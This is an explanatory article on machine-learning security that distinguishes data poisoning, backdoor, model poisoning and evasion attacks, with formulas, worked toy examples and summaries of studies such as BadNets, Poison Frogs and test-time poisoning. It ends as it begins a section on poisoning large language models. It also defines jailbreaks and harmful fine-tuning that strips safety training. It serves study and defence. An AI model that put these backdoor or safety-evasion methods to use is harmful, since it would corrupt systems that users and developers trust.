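# Data poisoning, backdoors, model poisoning and evasion attacks: how they differ and where they overlap

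## How a model is built and used, and what the four attack names refer to

Data poisoning, backdoors, model poisoning and evasion are attacks on machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters some of the examples that a model learns from. A backdoor makes a model behave as the attacker chose, but only when its input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Model poisoning corrupts a model by some route other than its training data. Evasion changes an input so that a finished model errs on it, without altering the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest known poisoning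 attack to 2006. That attack targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since attacked spam filters, image classifiers and large language models.

Writers on security often present the four names as if each attack could have only one. Whether that is right depends on what each name refers to, and understanding that requires knowing how a model is built and used.

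### From training data to weights

Suppose a company wants a spam filter. It starts with a training set D of many pairs (x, y), where x is an email and y is its label, spam or legitimate. The model is a mathematical function that takes an email and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, usually written θ. A simple filter may have one weight per word, while a large language model has billions. At first the weights are arbitrary, and the filter's answers are no better than guesses.

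Training changes the weights until the model's answers fit the labels. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats this with more examples, often millions of times.

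A model with a single weight w can illustrate the mechanism. Its answer is w·x and its loss is the squared error, (w·x − y)². With w = 0.5 and the example x = 2, y = 3, the answer is 1, the loss is 4 and the slope is 2·(1 − 3)·2 = −8. A step of size 0.05 against that slope raises w to 0.9 and the answer to 1.8, and reduces the loss to 1.44. If an attacker changes the label from 3 to −1 before training, the slope becomes +8, and a step of the same size lowers w to 0.1, which moves the model away from the correct answer. Data poisoning exploits the fact that a training program can work correctly and still learn from a false example.

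The training algorithm, A, is everything that turns the data D into the weights θ, so θ = A(D). It includes the loss function, the program code, the order of the examples and any random numbers the program draws.

Language models fit the same formula. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so the labels come from the text itself. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. D can stand for the data from both stages. Much of this data comes from the open web. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy a domain that a published dataset links to and replace the content there.

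In federated learning, D stays divided among many participants, such as the owners of mobile phones. A server sends out the current weights. Each participant computes an update from its own examples (a gradient, or the change in the weights after several steps), and the server combines the updates, in the simplest case by averaging them, before the next round. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that a malicious participant controls the content of the update as well as the data and labels on its own device. In the one-weight example, such a participant could report a slope of +8 without computing it from any example. But the attacker is limited by having access to only a small part of the training data.

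### The model in use

After training, the developer deploys the model and users send it queries. The weights normally stay fixed from then on. A spam filter's output depends only on the weights θ and the query x. A language model usually also receives standing instructions from the developer, documents that a search program has retrieved from a database, and perhaps a few worked examples of the task. This additional input is the context, C. The output of either model can be written as f(θ, C, x), with C empty for the spam filter.

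Context can do work that once required training, so an attacker may target it. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, links a trigger to a label through the context rather than through a training set. The weights of some deployed systems also change. Some developers retrain on what users send in, and some systems adjust their weights while answering, a technique called test-time adaptation. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself in real time from its conversations, and users poisoned it in less than 24 hours.

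The formula also shows where an attacker can interfere. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by capability, and these capabilities correspond fairly well to the symbols in the formula.

| Place | What the attacker does there | Capability in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training set D | Inserts or modifies examples, with or without power over the labels | Training data control |
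| Training algorithm A | Changes the source code, or a library on which it relies | Source code control |
| Updates inside A, in federated learning | Sends the server a false update | Model control |
| Weights θ | Alters the weights, or offers others a maliciously built model | Model control |
| Context C | Alters documents or web pages that will enter the model's input | Resource control |
| Query x | Alters an input, or composes queries | Testing data control; query access |

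Some of the confusion about model poisoning arises because "model control" covers two different positions. Someone who holds the weight file can set θ to anything, while a participant in federated learning can only send an update that the server will combine with everyone else's.

### Causative and exploratory attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) draws the main division among these attacks, using as its running example an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and flags break-ins. Causative attacks alter the training process by influencing the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone. In the notation above, a causative attacker changes D so that A yields a different θ, while an exploratory attacker takes θ as given.

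They crossed this division with two others. An attack may violate integrity, by getting something harmful past the system, or availability, by causing so many errors that the system becomes useless. It may also target one particular input or a broad class of them. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the resulting eight classes with spam. In its causative example, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that looks at single words and ignores their order. Once the filter has retrained on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the pitch gets through. In the exploratory example, the spammer obfuscates the spam until the existing filter passes it, which leaves the filter itself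 unchanged.

Barreno and colleagues also gave a reason to treat both under one theory. Many learning methods assume that training data and later inputs come from the same distribution, which is why a model with low loss on D should give good answers in use. An attacker with some control over either can break that assumption.

These categories do not match present-day terms exactly. In 2006, an exploratory attacker mainly probed the system for information about it. By 2010, the emphasis had shifted to inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which is close to what researchers now mean by evasion. In both papers, the definition of a causative attack mentions training data as the attacker's instrument, so it does not strictly cover someone who sends a false gradient or overwrites the weights, even though this also changes what the model has learned. The omission is hardly surprising, since federated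 learning came years later.

### The NIST definitions

The NIST report is voluntary guidance, but its authors wrote it to give the field a common vocabulary. It keeps the old division under plainer names, a training stage and a deployment stage, and places all poisoning attacks in the training stage. Vassilev and colleagues then define the terms as follows:

- Data poisoning is a poisoning attack "in which an adversary controls part of the training data".
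- Model poisoning is a poisoning attack that "operates through model control", where model control means power over the model's parameters, that is, its weights.
- A backdoor poisoning attack is one that causes "an adversary-selected behaviour" in response to inputs with a particular pattern.
- An evasion attack modifies an input at deployment to produce an adversarial example, "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior".

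These definitions use different criteria, so the categories can overlap. Data poisoning and model poisoning are defined by what the attacker controls, backdoors by how the resulting model responds, and evasion by a change made after training.

The meaning of model poisoning is also less settled than its one-line glossary entry suggests. Vassilev and colleagues describe it elsewhere in the glossary as "modifying the training process itself", but in the body of the report as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model". The second description can include changes made after training, even though poisoning attacks are supposed to belong to the training stage.

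### Conflicting usage

Backdoors have proved the hardest of the four to classify. Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning, "classified according to their adversarial objective". This list puts model poisoning beside backdoor poisoning, but model poisoning is a means rather than an objective. Earlier in the report, they treat it as a way of producing backdoors, writing that "Model poisoning attacks could result in either targeted or backdoor attacks".

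Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built a backdoor for image classifiers, begin their survey of backdoor attacks in *IU* with the sentence "Existing works distinguish between *data poisoning* and *model poisoning*." They treat both as ways of making a backdoor. Their description of data poisoning, which "embeds trigger patterns into a subset of training samples", excludes poisoning without a trigger. Goldblum and colleagues classify the attacks differently. They reserve the term "training-only attacks" for poisoning that needs no access to inputs after deployment, and put backdoors in a separate class of "attacks on both training and testing", because the trigger has to appear at test time. That reason is weaker when the trigger is an ordinary object that is in the scene anyway.

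Other papers from 2026 still classify backdoors in different ways. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls the backdoor attack "a specific type of data poisoning". *FAROS* (2026), a paper on federated learning, treats backdoors as the leading example of targeted model poisoning. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) says that they can arise "through several attack vectors" and that data poisoning is the most commonly studied of these. Much of this disagreement probably reflects what each group works on. Researchers who study attacks through datasets encounter backdoors as a kind of data poisoning, while those who study federated learning encounter them in the updates that participants send.

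Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, complained that the word "poisoning" is "underspecified and carries multiple interpretations". They use "data poisoning" when the attacker modifies only the training data, and "model poisoning" when the attacker modifies the training procedure, and possibly the data too, and gives the victim a finished model. They also treat having a trigger as the normal case, and describe poisoning without one as an attack with an "identity trigger", a trigger function that changes nothing. This makes other poisoning a special case of a backdoor, whereas Goldblum and colleagues treat the two as separate.

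The European Union's AI Act uses the term "model poisoning" in another sense. Its Article 15 applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* calls for measures against attempts to manipulate the training data set, "or pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". It does not mention backdoors by name. NIST classes a false update from a participant in federated learning as model poisoning, while the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes it as data poisoning. Such an update does not clearly fit the Act's wording, since it is neither a data set nor a pre-trained component.

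Even the meaning of "data poisoning" has begun to widen. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) credits NIST with a definition that covers "training or inference data", but the NIST glossary includes only training data. The mistake is understandable because the paper's attacker plants documents in a database that a model retrieves from during use, which is usually called poisoning too.

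*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a better arrangement, classifying attacks by both the attacker's goal and the attacker's capability. Data poisoning and model poisoning are capabilities, and a backdoor is a kind of goal, so the same attack can be listed under both headings. In general, the four names describe different aspects of an attack, so using one does not rule out the others.

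A participant in federated learning might, for example, paste a small yellow square onto some of its own pictures of stop signs, relabel them as speed limit signs, compute an update from them in the ordinary way and send it to the server. This is data poisoning because the attacker has altered training data. If the combined model then misreads stop signs with the square but reads all others correctly, it has a backdoor. Some of the writers above would also call this model poisoning because the corruption reached the server as a malicious client update. Months later, the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign, and a car misreads it. That sign is an altered input on which a finished model errs, which is very nearly NIST's wording for an adversarial example.

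## Attacks during training and attacks at inference

The attacker who uses a yellow square as a backdoor trigger acts twice, altering training pictures before training fixes the model's weights and altering a road sign afterwards. These steps pose different mathematical problems. Altering the pictures requires predicting how training on them will change the model, while altering the sign requires finding an input that the trained model gets wrong.

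### Evasion with the weights fixed

An evasion attacker takes θ as given. Starting from an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that solves this problem:

maximise L(x′, y; θ) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

L is the model's loss on x′ when the right answer is y, and only x′ varies. The function d measures how far x′ is from x, for instance by the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the maximum distance the attacker allows.

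Gradients help in evasion attacks as they do in training, but the attacker needs the slope of the loss for each number in the input instead of for each weight. In the one-weight model with w = 0.5, x = 2 and y = 3, the slope for the weight was −8, and the slope for the input is 2·(1 − 3)·0.5 = −2. Because the input's slope is negative, an evasion attacker leaves w unchanged and lowers x to raise the loss. Lowering x to 1.8 raises the loss from 4 to 4.41.

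In their 2018 survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli use a closely related objective, the model's score for the most likely wrong class minus its score for the right one. They also point out that an adversarial example does not have to be the smallest change that works. The common belief that it does goes back to early research that used such examples to study how unstable deep networks are. A malware writer does better to use the whole perturbation budget to get a confident misclassification than to stop just past the decision boundary. The constraint on changes also does not always concern appearance, since altered malware, for example, must still run.

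### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A poisoning attacker chooses data, and the training algorithm then fits θ to it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Slightly simplified, it reads:

maximise L(V; θ*) over δ in Δ,

where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D_p(δ); θ) over θ

Here D is the clean training data and D_p is the set of examples under the attacker's control. The symbol δ stands for the changes the attacker makes to those examples, and Δ for all the changes open to the attacker, who may be limited to small ones. The learner trains on both sets together, which is what D ∪ D_p(δ) means, and arrives at the weights θ*. V is a set of clean examples that the attacker collects as a stand-in for the inputs the model will meet later. L now measures the loss over a whole set of examples. (Biggio and Roli state the same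 problem but write w for the weights and keep θ for what the attacker knows.)

The inner problem is ordinary training, but the attacker's task is difficult because θ* depends on δ through all of that training. To have particular inputs misclassified, the attacker gives them the desired wrong labels and minimises the loss on them together with the loss on V, so that the model stays accurate elsewhere.

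In principle, each candidate δ requires a new round of training. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), found a practical way to search for δ when the target is a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They copied a training point, flipped its label and moved it in small steps towards higher validation loss, refitting the classifier after each step. The method works because the fitted solution changes smoothly as the point moves, so a formula gives the direction of the next step. For deep networks, that formula takes too much computation and is too unstable to use, so attackers approximate it or skip the optimisation and mislabel some examples. Mislabelling is still poisoning, although the two-level problem describes the best attack available and most attackers do not compute it.

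### A worked example

Suppose a classifier assigns each number to the class with the nearer mean. The training data has ten points of class A at 0 and ten points of class B at 10. The means are 0 and 10, so the threshold between the classes is 5, and the classifier assigns the input 6 to class B.

An evasion attacker changes the input from 6 to 4.9, and the classifier outputs A. The threshold is still 5, so every other input, including a 6 from someone else, gets the same output as before.

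A poisoning attacker instead adds two training points at 20 with the label A. The mean of class A becomes (10·0 + 2·20)/12 = 3.33, and the threshold moves to (3.33 + 10)/2 = 6.67. The model now classifies every input between 5 and 6.67 as A, including an unaltered 6, whoever submits it.

This case is simple enough to solve both levels by hand. The inner problem is training. If the attacker puts the two points at position p, class A has a mean of p/6 and the threshold is 5 + p/12. The outer problem is the attacker's choice of p. For 6 to be classified as A, p must be greater than 12, and if the attacker can use no number above 20, then 20 moves the threshold furthest.

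An attacker can also combine the attacks. An input of 7 is 2 away from the original threshold but only 0.33 from the poisoned one, so an attacker who has poisoned the training data needs a much smaller change to evade the classifier later.

### Models that learn from their queries

In the worked example, training ends before use begins. Test-time adaptation removes that separation by adjusting the model during use. For example, a model trained on clear photographs does badly in fog, so the system adjusts it using the unlabelled foggy queries. Many image networks rescale their internal signals by subtracting a mean and dividing by a measure of spread, and one common adjustment is to recompute both from the current batch of queries. Another is to take a gradient step on some of the weights, often one that makes the model's predictions more confident.

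Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked such systems by placing malicious images in the same batch as another user's image, without altering that image. They tested this on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with artificial snow, blur and similar damage. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, the model gave the victim's image the attacker's chosen label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. The tests assumed a strong attacker, who knew the model's weights and could read the rest of the batch.

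The attack has the same two-level form as poisoning, except that malicious queries replace the training examples and adaptation replaces training. Wu and colleagues still distinguish it from the older categories of evasion and data poisoning. They write that an evasion attacker perturbs the same input that the model gets wrong, and that a data poisoning attacker needs access to the training data.

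In most of their experiments, though, they ignored the gradient step and attacked only the mean and spread. Their success rate on ImageNet-C was highest against a method that makes no gradient step. That method recomputes the mean and spread for each batch, so the attack doesn't affect later batches. The same is true in the worked example if the classifier uses the mean of the current batch as its threshold. For the batch 1, 4, 6, 9, the threshold is 5. If an attacker adds 15 to the batch, the threshold becomes 7 and the 6 changes class, but the 15 has no effect on the next batch's threshold.

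In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) demonstrated an attack that does lasting damage. The attacker can only submit images and sees neither the target's weights nor its outputs. After 10 poisoned images, one model's accuracy fell from 76.20% to 41.83%. They measured this on separate images that arrived after the poisoned ones, so the altered weights must have caused the drop. They call the attack "test-time poisoning", and *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) uses the same term for malicious inputs that steer a deployed model's adaptation.

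It is less clear how exposed these systems are in practice. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier studies gave attackers unrealistic advantages. Wu and colleagues let the attacker read other users' queries, and Cong and colleagues let the attacker deliver all the poison before adaptation began. Su and colleagues removed both advantages and tested seven adaptation methods on CIFAR10-C, a set of small damaged photographs in ten classes. The average error was 18.28% without an attack, 20.05% under a modified version of Wu and colleagues' attack and 21.73% under a modified version of Cong and colleagues' attack.

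Su and colleagues' strongest new attack raised the average error to 36.25%, but the effect varied widely between adaptation methods. Error rose from 19.72% to 73.86% for TENT, a simple method that trains on every query, but only from 16.37% to 17.00% for ROID, which has more safeguards. The choice of adaptation method seems to matter more than whether the model adapts at all.

A more recent attack produces behavior that resembles a backdoor. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) started with a clean model and submitted slightly altered images during use. Other users' images in the same batch that carried a chosen mark then received the attacker's label about 90% of the time. Predictions on unmarked images stayed close to normal. Without the attack, only about 3% of marked CIFAR-10-C images received that label. The attacker knew the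 original weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. Averaging the model's weights over many updates reduced the success rate to about 13%, but varying the malicious images by blurring, cropping and flipping them raised it to about 41%.

Nguyen and Nguyen call the result "backdoor-like". The model's response fits the usual description of a backdoor, yet nobody had tampered with the training data or the model before deployment. NIST's scheme, which confines poisoning to the training stage, has no obvious place for this result.

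### Adversarial examples as training data

The same altered image can be used to attack a model during training or at inference. Fowl and colleagues (2021) poisoned the training of new models with adversarial examples, which researchers had developed to fool finished ones. According to Su and colleagues, the attacker perturbs each image until a model assigns it to the class numbered one higher than the correct one. A person still sees the original object, and the label is still right, but a network trained on such images does badly on clean ones. Cinà and colleagues doubt that attacks of this kind are practical, because an attacker who makes only small changes to correctly labelled images has to alter a large share of the training set to degrade a deep network, and few attackers control that much of it.

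The effect of training on an adversarial example depends on its label and on the data around it. In the worked example, the attacker turned a 6 from class B into 4.9. If this 4.9 is added to the twenty clean points with its true label, B, the mean of class B falls to 9.54 and the threshold to 4.77, so the retrained classifier classifies 4.9 correctly. This is adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion. If the 4.9 is instead added with the label A, which the deceived classifier gave it, the threshold rises to 5.22 and the retrained classifier also misclassifies an unaltered 5.1 from class B. A system that trains on its own predictions runs this risk.

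Experiments on test-time adaptation show the same dependence. Cong and colleagues poisoned three of the four adaptation techniques they attacked using a standard method for making adversarial examples, but changed the objective it maximised. One technique adapts by learning to predict how far an image has been rotated, so they perturbed images to make that auxiliary task fail. For the fourth technique, which only updates the mean and spread, random noise was enough.

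Ordinary adversarial examples are much weaker as poison. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10-C, the average error was 18.28% without an attack, 18.71% with ordinary adversarial examples and 19.21% with Fowl and colleagues' recipe. On CIFAR100-C, the same two attacks reduced the average error from 37.77% to 35.93% and 32.99%, respectively. Much of that reduction came from TENT, an adaptation method whose own updates harm its performance on this benchmark even without an attack. Fowl and colleagues' recipe is probably also weaker here because it depends on pairing a perturbed image with its original label, and adaptation uses no labels. An input that fools a model at inference may therefore do little harm, or even some good, when a model learns from it.

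Chat logs raise the same problem with a longer delay. A user's message to a chatbot with fixed weights is a query, but it becomes part of D if the developer later fine-tunes the next version on logged conversations. Biggio and colleagues had already pointed out in 2012 that an attacker who cannot directly access a training database may still be able to add to it, because security firms collect malware for training from public repositories and honeypots (decoy computers that attract attacks).

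Someone who writes a message to get past the current filter may have no interest in affecting the next one. If a careful reviewer labels the message correctly, it becomes a useful training example, much like the 4.9 labeled B. If the developer instead uses the deceived model's answer as the training target, the message becomes poison.

### Grouping attacks by what data does to the model

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* instead sorts attacks by whether they run from data to model, from model to data, from data to data, or from model to model. Its data-to-model family contains data poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks. In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker gives a fine-tuning service a small dataset that undoes a model's safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse.

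It makes sense to consider attacks during training and attacks at inference together because they can serve the same goal. An attacker who wants a language model to answer forbidden questions can try to retrain it or prompt it, and a developer who protects against only one leaves the model open to the other. Grouping them also makes sense now that the text users write to a model is used to train its successors.

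The mathematics fits this grouping less well. The survey gives the whole family a two-level formula in which malicious data enters a training set and the learner fits θ to it. For jailbreaks, however, it holds the parameters fixed and lets the attacker vary only the prompt. This is the evasion problem from the start of this section, except that a measure of forbidden output replaces the classification loss and the prompt must still resemble a harmless one. Yet the survey puts the making of adversarial examples in a different family, data-to-data, along with watermark removal.

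The grouping also obscures a difference in how long the effects last. A jailbreak prompt leaves the model unchanged and affects only the conversation it appears in. Fine-tuning on a harmful dataset changes the model's weights, so an attack that succeeds once affects everyone who uses those weights.

### Where to draw the boundary

Three tests could separate training-time attacks from inference-time attacks: when the attacker acts, when the harm occurs, and whether θ changes. These tests classify the cases above differently.

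| Case | When the attacker acts | What the attack changes | Which answers go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input to a fixed model | During use | The input | The answer to that input |
| Mislabelled training examples | Before use | θ | Answers to later users |
| Malicious queries, mean and spread only | During use | The mean and spread for one batch | Answers to others in that batch |
| Malicious queries, with a gradient step | During use | θ | Answers in that batch and possibly later ones |
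| Chat message that enters a fine-tuning set | During use of one model, before training of the next | The next model's θ | Answers from the next model |
| Jailbreak prompt | During use | The input | Answers in that conversation |

The timing of the harm is the least useful way to tell these attacks apart, because in every row the harm occurs while a model is in use. A poisoned spam filter causes no harm until it starts filtering mail. Even the "sponge" poisoning that Cinà and colleagues mention, which makes a model slow instead of inaccurate, takes effect only when someone sends a query.

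Classifying attacks by when the attacker acts is easy and works well for a model that a developer trains once and then freezes, but it can misclassify attacks when training continues. Malicious queries to a model that keeps learning arrive during deployment, so this test groups them with evasion even though they may change its weights. A chat message is also hard to classify because it comes after one model's training and before another's. Backdoors are hard to classify too, since they usually require one act before training and another during use.

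The best of the three tests is whether θ changes. Under this test, poisoning a deployed model that is still updating its weights counts as a training-time attack. This sounds odd, but it correctly implies that later users may be harmed. In the chat log case, the message can be an inference-time attack on the current model and a training-time attack on the next one. The test must be applied to a specific model's weights, because one model's use can supply another model's training data.

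The attack on the mean and spread is hard to classify as a training-time or inference-time attack. Wu and colleagues count these two numbers among the model's parameters, which makes it a training-time attack whose effect disappears with the batch. One can equally treat them as intermediate results, like any other signal inside the network. The attack then happens at inference, although it harms inputs that the attacker never touched.

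Su and colleagues suggest a further test that would classify this case the opposite way. They write that ordinary adversarial attacks degrade the attacker's own input, whereas test-time poisoning degrades other users' inputs. The test captures what is new about attacks within a batch, but who owns the input is a poor guide in general. If an attacker alters a stop sign and someone else's car misreads it, the attack is still evasion. A more exact test would be whether the attacker altered the input that the model gets wrong.

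"Inference-time" is probably the less misleading label for an attack on the mean and spread. "Training-time" suggests damage that a developer would have to remove from the model, but here the system discards the corrupted numbers as soon as the next batch arrives.

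## Poisoning with a trigger and poisoning without one

Training-time attacks all change θ, but the resulting models can fail in different ways. One poisoned model may misread road signs in general, another may misread only the sign on one particular corner, and a third may misread any sign with a yellow square on it. Only the third has a backdoor in the usual sense. Researchers treat these as separate kinds of poisoning, although some attacks fall between them.

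### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Cinà and colleagues distinguish kinds of poisoning by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to raise the model's error on clean test inputs in general. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on a specific set of clean inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger and have a label the attacker chose, so that the model later gives this label to inputs with the trigger.

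In the two-level problem from the previous section, only the outer level differs between them:

- Indiscriminate: maximise L(V; θ*)
- Targeted: minimise L(V; θ*) + L(V_t; θ*)
- Backdoor: minimise L(V; θ*) + L(V_t with the trigger added; θ*)

V is again the set of clean examples, and V_t contains the inputs the attacker wants misclassified, with the attacker's labels. Targeted and backdoor poisoning therefore have the same objective except for the trigger.

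Both also keep the loss on V low, which hides the attack from anyone who measures accuracy on clean data. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers that accuracy, so the same test can reveal it. Cinà and colleagues point out that a dishonest contractor who trains models for customers could not use this attack, because the customer would test the model and reject it. Indiscriminate poisoning also tends to need a noticeable share of the data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 result by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang in which an attacker who could modify 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences.

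### A backdoor as a second task

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor without reference to poisoned data. A model has a main task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. It has a backdoor if it also performs a second task, chosen by the attacker, on a certain set of inputs. A predicate, which is a function that returns only 0 or 1, picks out this set. They call it Bd, and Bd(x) = 1 means that x contains the trigger. The backdoored model θ* then behaves as follows:

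- if Bd(x) = 0, θ*(x) = y, the correct answer
- if Bd(x) = 1, θ*(x) = y*, the attacker's answer

The output the attacker wants can vary with the input. In one experiment, a model that counts the faces in a photograph switches to recognising particular people when the trigger is present. The two tasks conflict on inputs with the trigger, where Bd(x) = 1, so these inputs must make up only a small part of normal inputs for the model to stay accurate at its main task.

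Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had already used a predicate in this way in *BadNets* (2017), but they compare the backdoored model's answer on a triggered input with an honestly trained model's answer and require the two to differ. This matters when the trigger alone can confuse a model. If a sticker hides half of a stop sign and an honestly trained model also misreads the sign, the error is not evidence of a backdoor.

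### A classifier with a trigger

The nearest-mean classifier from the previous section can have a backdoor if its inputs have a second coordinate, t, to hold the trigger. Suppose the training data has ten points of class A at (0, 0) and ten of class B at (10, 0). The coordinate t is zero in all clean data, like a corner of an image that is always dark.

The unpoisoned classifier compares an input's squared distances to the two means, which are x² + t² for A and (x − 10)² + t² for B. The t² cancels, so the trigger has no effect and the classifier outputs A whenever x is below 5.

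The attacker now adds two points at (10, 30) with the label A. Apart from the trigger, they look like members of B. The mean of A moves to (20/12, 60/12), or (1.67, 5), and the classifier outputs A when

(x − 1.67)² + (t − 5)² < (x − 10)² + t²,

which simplifies to x < 4.33 + 0.6t.

For clean inputs, t is 0 and the threshold is 4.33 instead of 5. All twenty clean training points are still on the correct side. When t is 30, the threshold is 22.3, so the classifier assigns (10, 0) to B but (10, 30) to A. By setting t to 30, an attacker can make the classifier assign any B input with a first coordinate below 22.3 to A, including inputs that did not exist when the attacker wrote the poison.

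The backdoor also affects some inputs that don't have the exact trigger used in training. The classifier now labels clean inputs between 4.33 and 5 as B, and a trigger value of 9.5 is enough to make it label an input with x = 10 as A, although no training example had that trigger value. A nearest-mean classifier can only learn a trigger whose effect grows gradually with its value, while neural networks can learn sharper conditions.

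### BadNets

The stop sign with the yellow square comes from Gu and colleagues. They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks only its accuracy on held-out data. Their first experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner. They copied some training images, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, and put the copies in the training set. They tested the single pixel on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of triggered images got the attacker's label.

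They then attacked a detector for US road signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images and three broad classes of sign.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A detector trained without poisoned data averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the backdoored network classified a photo of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

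In a variant of the experiment, the network learned to give signs with the yellow square a random wrong label, and its accuracy on those signs was 1.3%. The network trained on clean data also lost accuracy when the square was present, but only from 90.0% to 82.0%. Most of the drop in the poisoned network's accuracy therefore comes from the poisoned training, though the square itself has a small effect.

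Part of the backdoor survived further training. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network without the backdoor.

Vassilev and colleagues describe BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack, and it relied mainly on poisoned data. But in the BadNets paper, Gu and colleagues allowed the attacker to change anything about training, and even to set the weights by hand. In some runs they also adjusted the step size and batch size to make training converge. Under Fendley and colleagues' definitions, this would be model poisoning.

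### Poison Frogs

Shafahi and colleagues wanted to control a model's answer on one chosen input that the attacker cannot alter. In their example, a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, so it can't use evasion or add a trigger.

They further assumed that the attacker has no power over labels. A network converts an image x into a list of numbers, f(x), called its features, and its last layer classifies the image from these. The attacker chooses a target image z, such as a fish, and a base image b from another class, such as a dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

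‖f(x) − f(z)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term moves the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person sees a dog in the poison image and labels it correctly. When the network trains on the poison, the boundary between the classes shifts to put it on the dog side, along with the unaltered fish, whose features are almost the same.

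In the first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues kept a pretrained network's features fixed and trained only its last layer, on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image. Every attack succeeded, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it was certain to fit the poison, which partly explains the perfect success rate. They warn against expecting 100% in general.

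A single poisoned image failed when training could change every layer of the network. When the network was trained on a frog image poisoned to target an airplane, its early layers changed until the frog's features were back among those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues therefore made 50 poisons from different CIFAR-10 base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. This succeeded about 60% of the time when the attacker wanted a bird classified as a dog.

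Even then, the network started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) first demonstrated clean-label poisoning against deep networks trained from random weights. The attack approximately solves the two-level problem instead of matching features. Goldblum and colleagues report that it also worked against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial training service.

Shafahi and colleagues write that the target gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class. This is a looser use of the word than in BadNets, because the target is an ordinary image and the attacker adds nothing to any image once the model is in use.

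### 250 poisoned documents

Gu and colleagues reported that their digit attack worked even when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data. For a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words, even 0.01% would be tens of millions of words. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers.

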